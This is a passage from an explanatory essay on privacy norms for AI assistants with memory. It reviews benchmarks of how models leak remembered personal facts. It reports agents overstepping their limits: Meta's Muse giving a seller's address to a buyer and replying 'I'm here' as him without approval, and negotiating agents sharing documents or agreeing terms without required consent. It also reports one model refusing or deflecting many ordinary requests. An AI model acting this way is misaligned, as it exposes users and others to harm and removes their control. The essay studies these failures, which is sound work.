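Like purpose limitation, minimisation is weak where companies choose their own purposes. If an employer wants to predict who will take sick leave, employees' diagnoses may well be necessary, and we need the norms of health care and work to explain why the employer still shouldn't have them. Apthorpe considers the weaknesses of the two standards largely separate, so applying both can reveal problems that one alone would not. He uses Discord's age checks and Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising to show how the two standards can lead to different conclusions.

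For an all-purpose assistant, however, the weaknesses overlap. When a company advertises its assistant as a companion that knows everything about the user, it changes what users expect and widens the assistant's purpose at the same time. The pairing works better if evaluators judge what information is necessary for each task. Booking a hotel, for example, requires a name, dates and a payment, however the assistant is advertised.

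### Accepting without approving

People may go along with a flow because they have no choice. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about educational software. Most were comfortable with how it handled their academic data, and they often assumed that anything a school had adopted must be safe. About half felt uneasy about tools that monitored their devices or behaviour. Since students often have to use such software, the study suggests that some of their acceptance may be compliance.

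Another presentation, by Lili Dudas and colleagues, described "impossible choices" facing young ChatGPT users. In cases from Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia, money and practical constraints could force people to share an account, where others might read their sensitive questions. Sharing an account under those constraints doesn't show that they accept a norm of letting others read those questions.

Resignation may affect survey answers less than one might expect, because people who have given up may still object when asked. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about sharing what AI had concluded or predicted about someone. To the researchers' surprise, people who felt more resigned about their data rated such sharing as less appropriate. If resigned people also keep using the products, their objection could show up in a survey but not in usage figures. When surveying people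 under compulsion, like the students, researchers should also ask what they would choose if refusing had no consequences.

### Who should write the defaults?

The user is the first candidate. Ana knows things that no rule-maker can, such as whether her manager is kind. But she can't speak for her brother, she may not foresee how the assistant will use a fact, and users tend to approve more sharing than a task requires. Requiring every user to write the norms from scratch would bring back notice and consent, with all its burdens.

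Surveys of the public are better for testing a default than for writing one. They would include the views of people like her brother, who have no settings to change, but averaging divided opinions can produce a norm that hardly anyone holds. At the symposium, Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo presented a survey of 500 people, covering 96 scenarios involving language models, in which answers varied substantially between individuals as well as between contexts. A majority can also overlook a danger that it doesn't face, as with the daughter's address.

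Nissenbaum's 2011 essay makes a good case for letting professions and regulators set the norm. Patients agree to operations they barely understand, and she thinks this works because they trust the safeguards behind the consent form, including doctors' long training, certification and professional codes. Online agreements lack such safeguards. But medicine's safeguards developed over centuries, while agents change within months, and no single profession covers an assistant that both discusses antidepressants and books hotels. Governments also have interests of their own, as the dispute over library records shows.

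In the meantime, developers set the norms by releasing products. They can act quickly and they know what their systems can do. But they reach different answers. Claude leaves health out of its memory by default, while ChatGPT may include it. The main problem is that developers profit from the norms they set. Nissenbaum quotes TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, which in discussions around the White House document supported letting industry define limits on data use "based on the unique needs of a company's business model". Google wrote that new services drive rapid shifts in what consumers expect. If so, as Nissenbaum points out, businesses shape the privacy expectations they should be meeting.

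Dividing responsibility for setting norms seems better than giving it all to one party. When an agent's task belongs to an established context such as medicine or banking, the agent should be bound by the professional and legal norms of that context. For other tasks, the developer will have to write the default because nobody else can do it in time. The developer should then be required to show that each task needs the data the agent uses, and to test the default with members of the public, especially people for whom a mistake would be dangerous.

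Individuals can still override these defaults by consent. Nissenbaum ends her essay by saying that once such protections are in place, there is still a "robust role for informed consent". Consent works better here than for a whole privacy policy, because the person has to understand only one exception. Ana could allow her sister's assistant to know about her treatment, or tell her own assistant to store nothing about it. To loosen a default, she should have to name the recipient or the use, so agreeing to "help with your tasks" wouldn't count. She also shouldn't be able to waive her brother's confidentiality for him. A company could still undermine these limits by asking for exceptions so often that people agree to everything, so the agent should let Ana propose exceptions and ask for one only when it can't finish the task otherwise.

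## Do models withhold remembered facts where they do not belong?

A good default protects Ana only if the model follows it. When her assistant writes to her manager, the model has to leave out her treatment but include what the manager needs. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving models private facts and a task, then checking which facts appear in the output.

### From one secret to a whole memory

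Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released an early test, ConfAIde, in 2023. Its four tiers gradually add people, motives and realistic meetings, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, cites the earlier result that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah describes a similar failure by a model that wrote an email telling everyone in a group what the others were giving as presents and reminding them to keep their gifts a surprise.

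In PrivacyLens, published in 2024, Yijia Shao and colleagues tested both how models answered questions about privacy and how they behaved as agents, and found a sharp gap between the two. A model might correctly answer that a manager shouldn't hear about a job search, then mention the search in an email anyway. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, describe one PrivacyLens case in which an agent read John's calendar and told his manager that he was "talking to a few companies about switching jobs".

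These tests typically gave the model one secret to protect and one piece of information to pass on. An assistant with persistent memory has a harder task because it may hold hundreds of facts, and whether it should share each one can depend on the recipient. For example, Ana's insurer may need her diagnosis to pay a claim, but her landlord doesn't need it to renew a lease.

### How CIMemories works

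CIMemories, which researchers at Meta released in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests a whole memory at once. Its main results cover 10 invented people. For each person, the researchers picked three life events, such as a divorce, a job promotion or a serious illness, from a list. They had a language model write facts about each event in nine areas of life, including health, finance, housing and relationships. Each person's profile contains 147 facts on average.

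The researchers paired each profile with about 45 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank loan officer for a personal loan. The tested model receives all the person's facts as text, in a format taken from ChatGPT's memory, and has to write the complete message. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then identifies which facts the message reveals.

GPT-5 had already labelled the facts for each task. On average, 6.7 were necessary, 83.7 were inappropriate, and about 56 were ambiguous. The researchers left the ambiguous facts out of the scores.

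The benchmark has two measures:

- Violation is the percentage of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. It covers every fact that at least one task required the model to withhold.
- Completeness is the percentage of necessary facts that a message conveys, averaged over the tasks.

A model has to do well on both violations and completeness, because it could avoid all violations by writing nothing and get perfect completeness by copying out its whole memory.

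Violation is a worst-case measure, so it rises with use. A model's output varies from run to run, and the researchers therefore ran each task five times. If a fact has a probability p of leaking in one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5% chance of a leak per run, five runs give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Adding tasks has the same effect. By the benchmark's averages, the model has to keep a typical fact out of about 26 tasks, or about 130 messages over five runs. If every fact had a 0.22% chance of leaking into each message, a quarter of the facts would leak at least once, so a violation score of 25% doesn't mean that a given fact is likely to leak into a given message. But even that rate would not be harmless, because about 84 facts could leak into each message. If the leaks were evenly spread, about one message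 in six would contain at least one.

### What CIMemories found

| Model | Violation over five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but left out more than half of what recipients needed, while Qwen-3 32B conveyed more but leaked far more. Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models usually trade completeness for fewer violations. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-5 conveyed almost as much as Qwen-3 with little more than a third of the violations, and Mistral 7B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so some models are better at distinguishing necessary facts from inappropriate ones.

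The completeness scores look low partly because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, counted a fact only if the message stated its entire value explicitly. A loan application that rounded an income of $72,000 to "about $70,000" would presumably get no credit for including it. The same rule also misses some leaks. If Ana's assistant blamed her missed deadline on "an ongoing health problem", the message would probably not count as a leak.

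GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when each task ran five times. The 9.6% figure is closest to ordinary use, since Ana would normally send one version of each message. The five-run figure shows how much the output varies. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this behaviour "arbitrary and unstable", but some facts seem to have leaked repeatedly while others were fairly safe. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five runs would have raised the rate from 9.6% to about 40%, rather than 25.1%.

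Many errors came from choosing the wrong details within the right subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office about a change in someone's finances, it conveyed 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five runs it also leaked 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Another message gave a company's benefits coordinator the case number of the person's divorce, when the coordinator may well need to know about the divorce but not its case number. Cruder errors included telling a bank loan officer how much weight the applicant had lost and telling an emergency room about a bonus that an employer was withholding.

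Larger Qwen-3 models did better, but the gains levelled off. A version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons before answering had fewer violations than the ordinary version, with almost no change in completeness. GPT-5's violations rose steadily as more inappropriate facts were added to its memory while the necessary ones stayed the same.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving GPT-5 three alternatives to the ordinary prompt. One told it that the task had to succeed, and another told it to share only necessary information. The strictest told it to put privacy above everything else and share only facts "whose omission would make the purpose impossible to achieve". The two stricter prompts reduced both violations and completeness, while the prompt that stressed success raised both. GPT-5's scores moved by degrees, so the researchers overstate the result when they conclude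 that models overgeneralise, "sharing everything or nothing" instead of judging each fact. But the prompts mainly changed how much GPT-5 disclosed and did little to improve its choice of facts. Some of the lost completeness also follows from the strictest prompt's wording, which ruled out facts that would help a loan application but were not indispensable.

Training can improve or worsen the scores. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the same benchmark on a small Qwen model and used training to reduce its violations after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training a model to be helpful, even without harmful material, could make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

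### Do newer models do better?

All eight models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Later benchmarks cover newer models, but their tasks and ways of counting leaks differ, so their percentages can't be compared with those of CIMemories or with one another.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models, mostly from 2025, a short list of memories and a question from a different area of life. A judge model then rated whether irrelevant memories had distorted the answer. Half of the models failed on more than 53% of the 200 questions. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Memories of someone's education most often distorted answers to questions about health.

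Another 100 questions could be answered well only with a memory. GPT-4o, which had failed 13% of the first set, failed 53% of these, so it seems to have avoided irrelevant memories partly by making little use of memory at all. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the first set and 2% of the second, so a model can be fairly good at both. The trade-off was worse when the researchers filtered memories by closeness in meaning before they reached the model. The strictest filter reduced leakage from 50% to zero, but raised failures on the questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%.

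These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. They also judged answers by relevance, which is a narrower standard than contextual integrity, though it is close to what interviewees complained about when assistants brought up old facts.

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that replied to other people on their users' behalf. The researchers created messages, blog posts, purchases and AI chats for 48 invented users, and planted secrets in them, such as a surprise party. A second model played an acquaintance who tried to get the secret out of the assistant in up to ten rounds of conversation. On average, five models from 2025 revealed the whole secret to someone who shouldn't know it in 15.8% of conversations. About 36%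 of the time, they also withheld secrets from people entitled to know them. Asking directly worked hardly any better than steering the conversation towards a related subject.

The newest models have been tested as agents working across several apps. In these tests, the private facts are in emails, calendars and documents, not in persistent memory. But once the text is in the context window, the model must make the same decision about what to leave out.

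In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies taken from a shopping list that also contains personal items. Twelve of the agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything the recipient needed in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything needed in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused or deflected 41.9% of the requests. It leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

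*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on 936 tasks in apps such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to update a manager on job candidates. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included one applicant's disclosure of a criminal record, which the manager was not authorized to see. The table shows six of the twelve agents. Several use the same model with different agent software, which connects the model to its tools.

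| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.6 in OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

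All of these agents can do the work, so the leaks don't come from a lack of general ability. The software running the model also affects leaks, as the two rows for Claude Opus 5 show. If every task had carried the same independent 32.5% risk on each run, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code would have leaked at least once in 86% of tasks over five runs, but it did so in 46%. Many tasks were therefore reliably safe for this agent and others reliably unsafe, which gives developers specific failures to fix.

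Like PersistBench, these are stress tests. Guo, Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked, and worded the requests to lead agents to copy too much, for example by asking for the source's exact wording. Goel and Gurevych also selected difficult scenarios, and advise using their rates only to rank agents. The results show large differences between models, but they don't imply that a third of Ana's messages would contain a leak.

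There is less evidence from the products themselves. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) gave Gemini invented personal facts in earlier chats, then had it send emails. Gemini disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a miscarriage and a family estrangement. The demonstration appears to have relied on content crafted to draw the facts out, so it shows that Gemini can disclose remembered facts in emails, but not how often it does so in normal use.

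### Sensitive facts and out-of-place facts

Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the twelve agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. The agents also violated laws about medical and credit records less often than they violated general rules on handling personal data. Identifiers such as social security numbers also leaked far less than other facts in the Gemini demonstration.

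Models seem to have learned which types of information are sensitive better than they have learned which recipients should have them, and contextual integrity requires knowing the right recipients. A model can protect a card number without understanding the situation, because sharing it is dangerous almost anywhere. But it has to understand the situation to recognize that a restaurant preference is harmless in a booking and out of place in a job reference. These agents may protect Ana's diagnosis better than the fact that she cried at work, which isn't an obviously sensitive type of information but could harm her as much if her manager found out.

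However, some of the gap may come from the benchmark. A human annotator reviewed a sample of the labels in *AgentCIScope*, and one disagreement was about personal preferences, which the annotator thought hotel staff could reasonably receive to give better service. If other labels in that category are equally debatable, some of the 84.7% were not really leaks.

### Must a discreet assistant be less useful?

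Mireshghallah and colleagues called the trade-off between violation and completeness fundamental. Later results make that doubtful, because instructions have improved both at once.

When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told their assistants to protect users' secrets, average leakage fell from 15.8% to 5.1%. The assistants also withheld secrets less often from people entitled to know them, about 28% of the time instead of 36%. But one model, Kimi K2, leaked more under direct questioning than it had without the instruction. The instruction also didn't change the search step, which still retrieved secrets in about 62% of turns with people who shouldn't know them. Protection therefore depended entirely on the model not repeating what it had just read.

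Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions on three models. One required the agent to name the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before writing anything. With this instruction, leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2% among the requests that agents attempted, and the proportion of messages containing everything the recipient needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A plain instruction to use only the fields that the task required also improved both figures. But using a separate model to remove private details from finished drafts made them much less useful, because that model had no information about the task and deleted necessary facts as well.

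Similar instructions failed in CIMemories. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because *PrivacyBench* also used models from 2025. The difficulty of the choice probably matters more. A CIMemories message must include about seven of 147 facts, often from the same area of life as facts it must leave out. It is easier to keep one secret, or to separate printer paper from personal shopping. The measures also differ, since completeness in CIMemories falls whenever a message omits even one necessary fact. The instruction to name the recipient's norms is promising because it makes the model carry out a short version of Nissenbaum's procedure, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a memory as large and tangled as those in CIMemories.

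### Who decided what was private?

All these scores depend on labels that a person or model gave each fact beforehand. In CIMemories, GPT-5 wrote the labels while playing three characters based on surveys by the privacy researcher Alan Westin. The fundamentalist distrusts organisations that ask for personal information, the pragmatist weighs benefits against intrusion, and the unconcerned person readily gives up privacy for better services. GPT-5 labelled every fact ten times in each role. The researchers kept a label only if all three characters agreed every time, and treated everything else as ambiguous.

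Before CIMemories came out, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argued in *Position* that such work applies contextual integrity inadequately. They examined nine earlier studies, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Seven specified all five parameters of a flow, but none used norms in the theory's sense or mentioned the second stage of evaluation.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mainly object that researchers substitute laws or survey answers for norms. The law may permit something that violates privacy, such as photographing a stranger on a train, and people surveyed may object to a flow of information that contextual integrity justifies, such as doctors' reports of certain diseases. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model's answer can change when someone rewords a question or reorders the options.

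Much of this applies to CIMemories. Its labels came from GPT-5, which was prompted to give, in character, the information necessary to the task and "the information that you would not want to share". The labels therefore combine necessity with the personal preferences of imaginary people. Westin's characters are also an odd choice for many of the tasks, because they describe attitudes to companies and governments. Whether someone trusts a bank with their data reveals little about what they would tell a former partner. The prompt takes only the user's point of view, although events such as infidelity and custody battles involve other people. If Ana's profile mentioned her brother's debts, the label would depend on whether someone like Ana wanted to share them.

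There is a reasonable defence of the benchmark. Each profile can require more than 9,000 labels, too many for people to write by hand, and people would disagree about a lot of them. The researchers kept only unanimous cases to count only serious violations. No one needs a full analysis of the purposes of banking to see that a loan officer shouldn't receive a report on the applicant's weight. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that their criticisms don't make such work obsolete, but they ask researchers to be more careful about claiming to measure privacy as the theory defines it.

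The defence is weaker where it relies on GPT-5's judgments matching people's. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. But if GPT-5 is more cautious, it will label some acceptable disclosures as inappropriate, and the violation scores will be too high. The unconcerned character should limit this error. Still, because GPT-5 plays all three characters, their judgments are not independent, and their agreement may show only that GPT-5 answers consistently.

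GPT-5's score is more informative than the other models' because only GPT-5 was tested against its own labels. It leaked a quarter of the facts that it had unanimously labelled inappropriate, so it didn't follow its own norms, whether or not they are the right ones. This resembles the gap that PrivacyLens found between how models answer questions and how they act, and it suggests that much of the problem is applying a judgment while writing, not forming one.

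Human checks offer some support for labels of this kind. *AgentCIScope* used a similar method, with GPT-5.4 playing the same three characters, and added a check against privacy laws. A human annotator agreed with 94.3% of 157 labels that a fact should stay private and 99.4% of 180 labels that it could be shared. But agreeing with a proposed label is easier than choosing one independently, and the annotator's doubts concerned the kind of detail that people dispute. For example, the annotator thought a scholarship committee might properly receive an applicant's detailed academic record.

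Larger groups agree much less. Zhang, Guo and Li had 300 Americans rate the harm of disclosures in six PrivacyLens scenarios. The ratings varied between participants and matched the benchmark's norms better in some scenarios than in others. In the survey by Guo, Xu and colleagues described earlier, people mostly agreed that less detail was safer but set different limits. CIMemories leaves out cases where its characters disagreed. This makes its labels easier to defend, but its scores don't cover the disputed cases, where an assistant most needs help finding the norm.

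Researchers can't get better labels just by recording which drafts people approve. Before Zhang and colleagues mentioned privacy, they had participants write a reply and then compare it with an agent's reply that disclosed more. Almost half preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If participants had sent the versions they liked, the rate of disclosures that they later rated as harmful would have risen from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how one counts those who liked both. Many were judging the tone and wording. This also makes it less likely that Ana can reliably catch a stray health fact by reading the draft, although a warning that pointed to the fact might help.

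Another solution is to take the labels from the user's choices. In *PrivacyBench*, people are entitled to know a secret if the user has shared it with them. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) labels each task by whether it needs private information and, if so, whether the user has consented. Such labels are clearer than simulated opinions, and they account for users' unusual preferences. But they test whether the assistant obeys the user, which is closer to notice and consent than to contextual integrity. If researchers extended them to facts about other people, an assistant that revealed the brother's debts with Ana's permission would get a perfect score.

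## What changes when agents share information with other agents and users?

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the sale. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer had brought his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes, and thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

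Bot Mutiny reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he says he never let Muse give it to buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* adds that a standing setting let Muse act on his Marketplace messages, and that he expected Muse to ask for approval again before any visit. When the story broke, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them.

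Under notice and consent, the verdict depends on that unclear point and, as with the notice Ana read, on how strictly one reads the permission. A strict reading requires Robb to approve each visit, while a loose one lets a single setting cover every stranger who writes in later, even though Robb knew nothing about them when he switched it on.

Contextual integrity gives a clearer answer. A careless evaluator could miss the violation because the data subject (the seller), the information (a pickup address) and the recipient (a buyer) are all ordinary for a private sale. But Muse's message broke the transmission principle, which is that a seller gives out the address only after agreeing that this person may come at this time. Robb had not agreed to any meeting. Consent was missing, but the norm of private sales determines what the seller must consent to. Benchmarks that only label which facts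 a recipient needs might well have scored Muse's message as complete and free of leaks, because a buyer does need the address.

The case also shows that it can be unclear who the sender is. A seller who writes "I'm here" vouches for it, but Muse could send the same words without being able to vouch for them. It can also be unclear who the recipient is. If Ana's assistant writes to a hotel's booking agent, it may be telling the hotel, the company that runs the agent, and anyone else the agent serves.

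### When colleagues share an agent

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that serve a whole team at once. Its 265 invented scenarios cover nine workplace decisions, such as assigning tickets, scheduling meetings and discharging hospital patients. One user needs a result that depends partly on facts held by colleagues. Everyone cooperates, and each task can be solved without revealing anything that shouldn't be shared.

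Every fact has two labels, one for whether it is fit for the task and one for which users may see it. Suppose Avi has a medical appointment at ten. Whoever schedules a meeting needs to know that Avi is unavailable from ten to eleven, but the reason is unfit for that task, even if the scheduler works in HR and already knows it. A fact can also be necessary for the task but off limits to a colleague whose agent relays it. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the fitness labels and 80.6% of the visibility labels.

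The researchers compared three designs, using eight models and a strict privacy instruction. On average, the models shared 36.8% of the facts that were unfit to share when a single agent held everyone's information, 26.4% when each user had an agent and a coordinator passed messages between the agents, and 19.0% when the agents wrote to each other directly. These are worst-case rates, as in CIMemories, because a fact counted as shared if it leaked in any of three runs.

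Much of the improvement came from sharing less information overall, including facts the task needed. Averaged over the models, the single agent gathered 96% of those facts, the coordinated agents 70% and the agents that wrote directly 57%. Between 80% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and design, but one stray or missing fact was enough to fail a run.

Gupta and colleagues set the single agent's visibility violation rate at 100% by definition, since all users talk to the same agent. That choice is debatable, because an HR officer also hears employees' secrets, yet telling her is not the same as telling the whole office. A shared agent could in principle be as discreet, and a rate set by definition doesn't measure whether it is.

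The type of memory affected where the leaks occurred. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a coordinator. Private memory gives each agent its own store, shared memory is one store that every agent can read and write, and hybrid memory combines the two.

| Memory | Needed facts gathered | Unfit facts shared | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong user | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
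| None | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% | 12.7 |
| Private | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 12.3 |
| Shared | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% | 6.1 |

With a shared store, agents looked things up instead of asking, so they sent half as many messages and gathered more of the information they needed, but exposure to the wrong user tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol put about as many confidential facts in the shared store under hybrid memory, even though each agent could have kept them in its own store, which should have prevented the exposure. Exposure rose similarly when agents wrote to each other directly, from 13.4% without memory to about 34% with either shared or hybrid memory.

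A fact counts as "exposed" here if a colleague's agent could read it, even if the colleague never saw it. On the other hand, each memory lasted for only one task, so the figures leave out what would build up in a team's store over a year.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the models' own judgment. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. It shared 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, like the reason for Avi's absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but that the rules for the decision excluded. In the ticket task, warning the model that a detail was sensitive only reduced violations from 18.0% to 16.5%. Supplying a neutral version, such as "unavailable from ten to eleven", reduced them to 4.9%, but someone else had already made the difficult decision about what to withhold.

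This diagnosis explains the unfit facts better than the exposed ones. Some of the excluded facts may have been merely irrelevant, so the 42.9% probably overstates the harm to privacy. When agents wrote to each other directly in the ticket task, seven of the eight models exposed between 54% and 61% of hidden facts, although the same seven ranged from 21% to 50% in scheduling meetings. The narrow range in the ticket task suggests that something in its setup exposed the facts, regardless of the model's choices.

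### Bosses, peers and outsiders

Rank also matters in an office, where a remark that is fine between colleagues can be damaging if it reaches the boss. *CI-Work*, a 2026 Microsoft benchmark by Fu, Qin and colleagues, tested nine models from 2025 or earlier on 125 tasks. In each task, the agent searches its user's emails, chats and calendar, then writes to someone. There are normally four facts that the message needs and four that it should leave out. In one task, a data scientist asks the department head for more computing budget after some failed training runs. The agent's search also finds that the team plays video games while the machines are down.

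Depending on the model, between 15.8% and 50.9% of messages contained at least one sensitive fact. The models conveyed between 53.1% and 96.2% of the needed ones. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also conveyed least. Grok-3 leaked most and conveyed 95.0%, while GPT-4.1 conveyed almost as much with half as many leaking messages. GPT-5's results for the five directions were:

| Recipient | Messages with a leak | Sensitive facts leaked | Needed facts conveyed |
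|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 36.0% | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Subordinate | 24.0% | 6.9% | 92.0% |
| Peer | 41.7% | 18.1% | 94.8% |
| Someone in another part of the organisation | 20.8% | 13.0% | 85.5% |
| Outsider | 16.7% | 4.2% | 96.9% |

Each direction had only about 25 tasks, so one message shifts a row by about four points. Across all nine models, though, leaks to superiors were significantly more common than leaks to subordinates, and leaks to outsiders were generally less common. The models seem to have learned that company business should stay inside the company, but they are worse at following the norms for sharing it internally.

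GPT-5 leaked more private information in response to some ordinary requests, such as when the user stressed that the message should be thorough. When the user listed places to look, the share of messages with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent also conveyed fewer of the needed facts. Telling it to consider the roles of sender and recipient before writing reduced the share of messages with a leak from 27.8% to 22.1%, but conveyance of needed facts also fell, from 93.0% to 84.9%. A similar instruction improved both measures in Goel and Gurevych's study. The instruction may therefore help less when private and useful facts are in the same long documents, as they are in Fu and colleagues' tasks.

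### When the other agent works for someone else

The recipients in these office tests have nothing to gain from the user, but a landlord's agent may profit from whatever Ana's assistant lets slip. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales for a simulated person. The person sets terms the agent may accept on its own, terms it must ask about first, and a limit it must never exceed. The agent also needs the person's approval before sharing certain documents.

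The agent negotiates against a scripted opponent. If the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that and doesn't move. When a careful rule-based agent gave away its limit in one sentence, its gain fell from 70% of what was achievable to nothing. Liu made the opponent harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit such a slip, so a real leak would usually do less harm.

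The models disclosed the person's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 2% to 23%, they agreed to terms or shared a protected document without the approval they needed, which is essentially what Robb complained about. Of the agreements they reached, 48% broke at least one duty that Liu took from the law of agency. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and stronger models might do better. But the rule-based agent, which Liu wrote with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built, negotiated faithfully in 92% of them, compared with 75% for the best model.

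The "ask first" band seems a good form of consent for agents because people don't have to approve every message or let one setting count as approval of everything that follows. Robb could have let Muse haggle freely but required it to ask before inviting anyone to his home.

An agent can't always stay silent, however. In the 200 negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), the agents need the private facts to solve the task. An agent that has to disclose something then depends on what the recipient does with it.

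### Three acceptable steps to the wrong person

Suppose Ana asks for no night shifts because her antidepressant makes her drowsy.

1. Her assistant tells the HR department's agent about the antidepressant, because the company requires a medical reason and Ana has agreed to give one.
2. The HR agent tells the agent that draws up the rota, which has to keep her away from driving and machinery as well as nights.
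3. The rota agent sends the new rota to her manager's agent with a reason for each change, because managers are entitled to know why a rota has changed.

Each rule is sensible, but Ana's manager now knows that she takes an antidepressant. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) calls this transitive disclosure.

Consent works badly for this chain. If Ana agreed only that HR could know, the second step broke her terms, even though it protects her from an accident. If she agreed to any sharing needed to arrange her shifts, she arguably agreed to the third step too. Applying contextual integrity leads to the right answer on the third step, but only if the evaluator knows that Ana originally told HR in confidence. The rota agent may lack that information, since it has an entry in a staff record and a rule about explaining changes.

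One solution is to judge the whole path before releasing the fact. For a path of n steps, the rule is:

acceptable = A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ

Here each A is the usual five-parameter verdict on one step. It takes into account what the recipient has already received, because two disclosures that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. In Ana's case A₃ fails, so the system can either block the fact at the start or release it and remove it before the third step. The second option is better here because the rota agent needs the fact.

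Wu, Delattre and Cao compared ways to prevent unauthorised disclosures in 144 cases, each with four agents, one or two of which an attacker controlled. Without protection, an average run had 15.8 unauthorised disclosures. Checking only the first release from memory reduced this to 10.5, and checking each transfer as it happened reduced it to 6.1. Judging the information's path in advance reduced it to 1.5 when the system removed facts along the way and 0.6 when it blocked them at the start. Task accuracy fell slightly, from 81.0% without protection to 80.0% with removal and 77.9% with blocking.

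The method needs a plan that stays fixed during the task and a supervisor that can see every agent. That may be realistic within one company, but it usually isn't between companies, as *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out, because shared oversight ends at the company's boundary. Ana's assistant, for example, can't see what a hotel's agent will do next.

Information that an agent shares can come back to it in a new form. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) gives the example of a traveller whose agent sends a passport number to an airline at check-in. The traveller later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, and unless the agent has kept a log of what it told the airline, nothing marks the number as private.

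### What label would have to travel with the fact?

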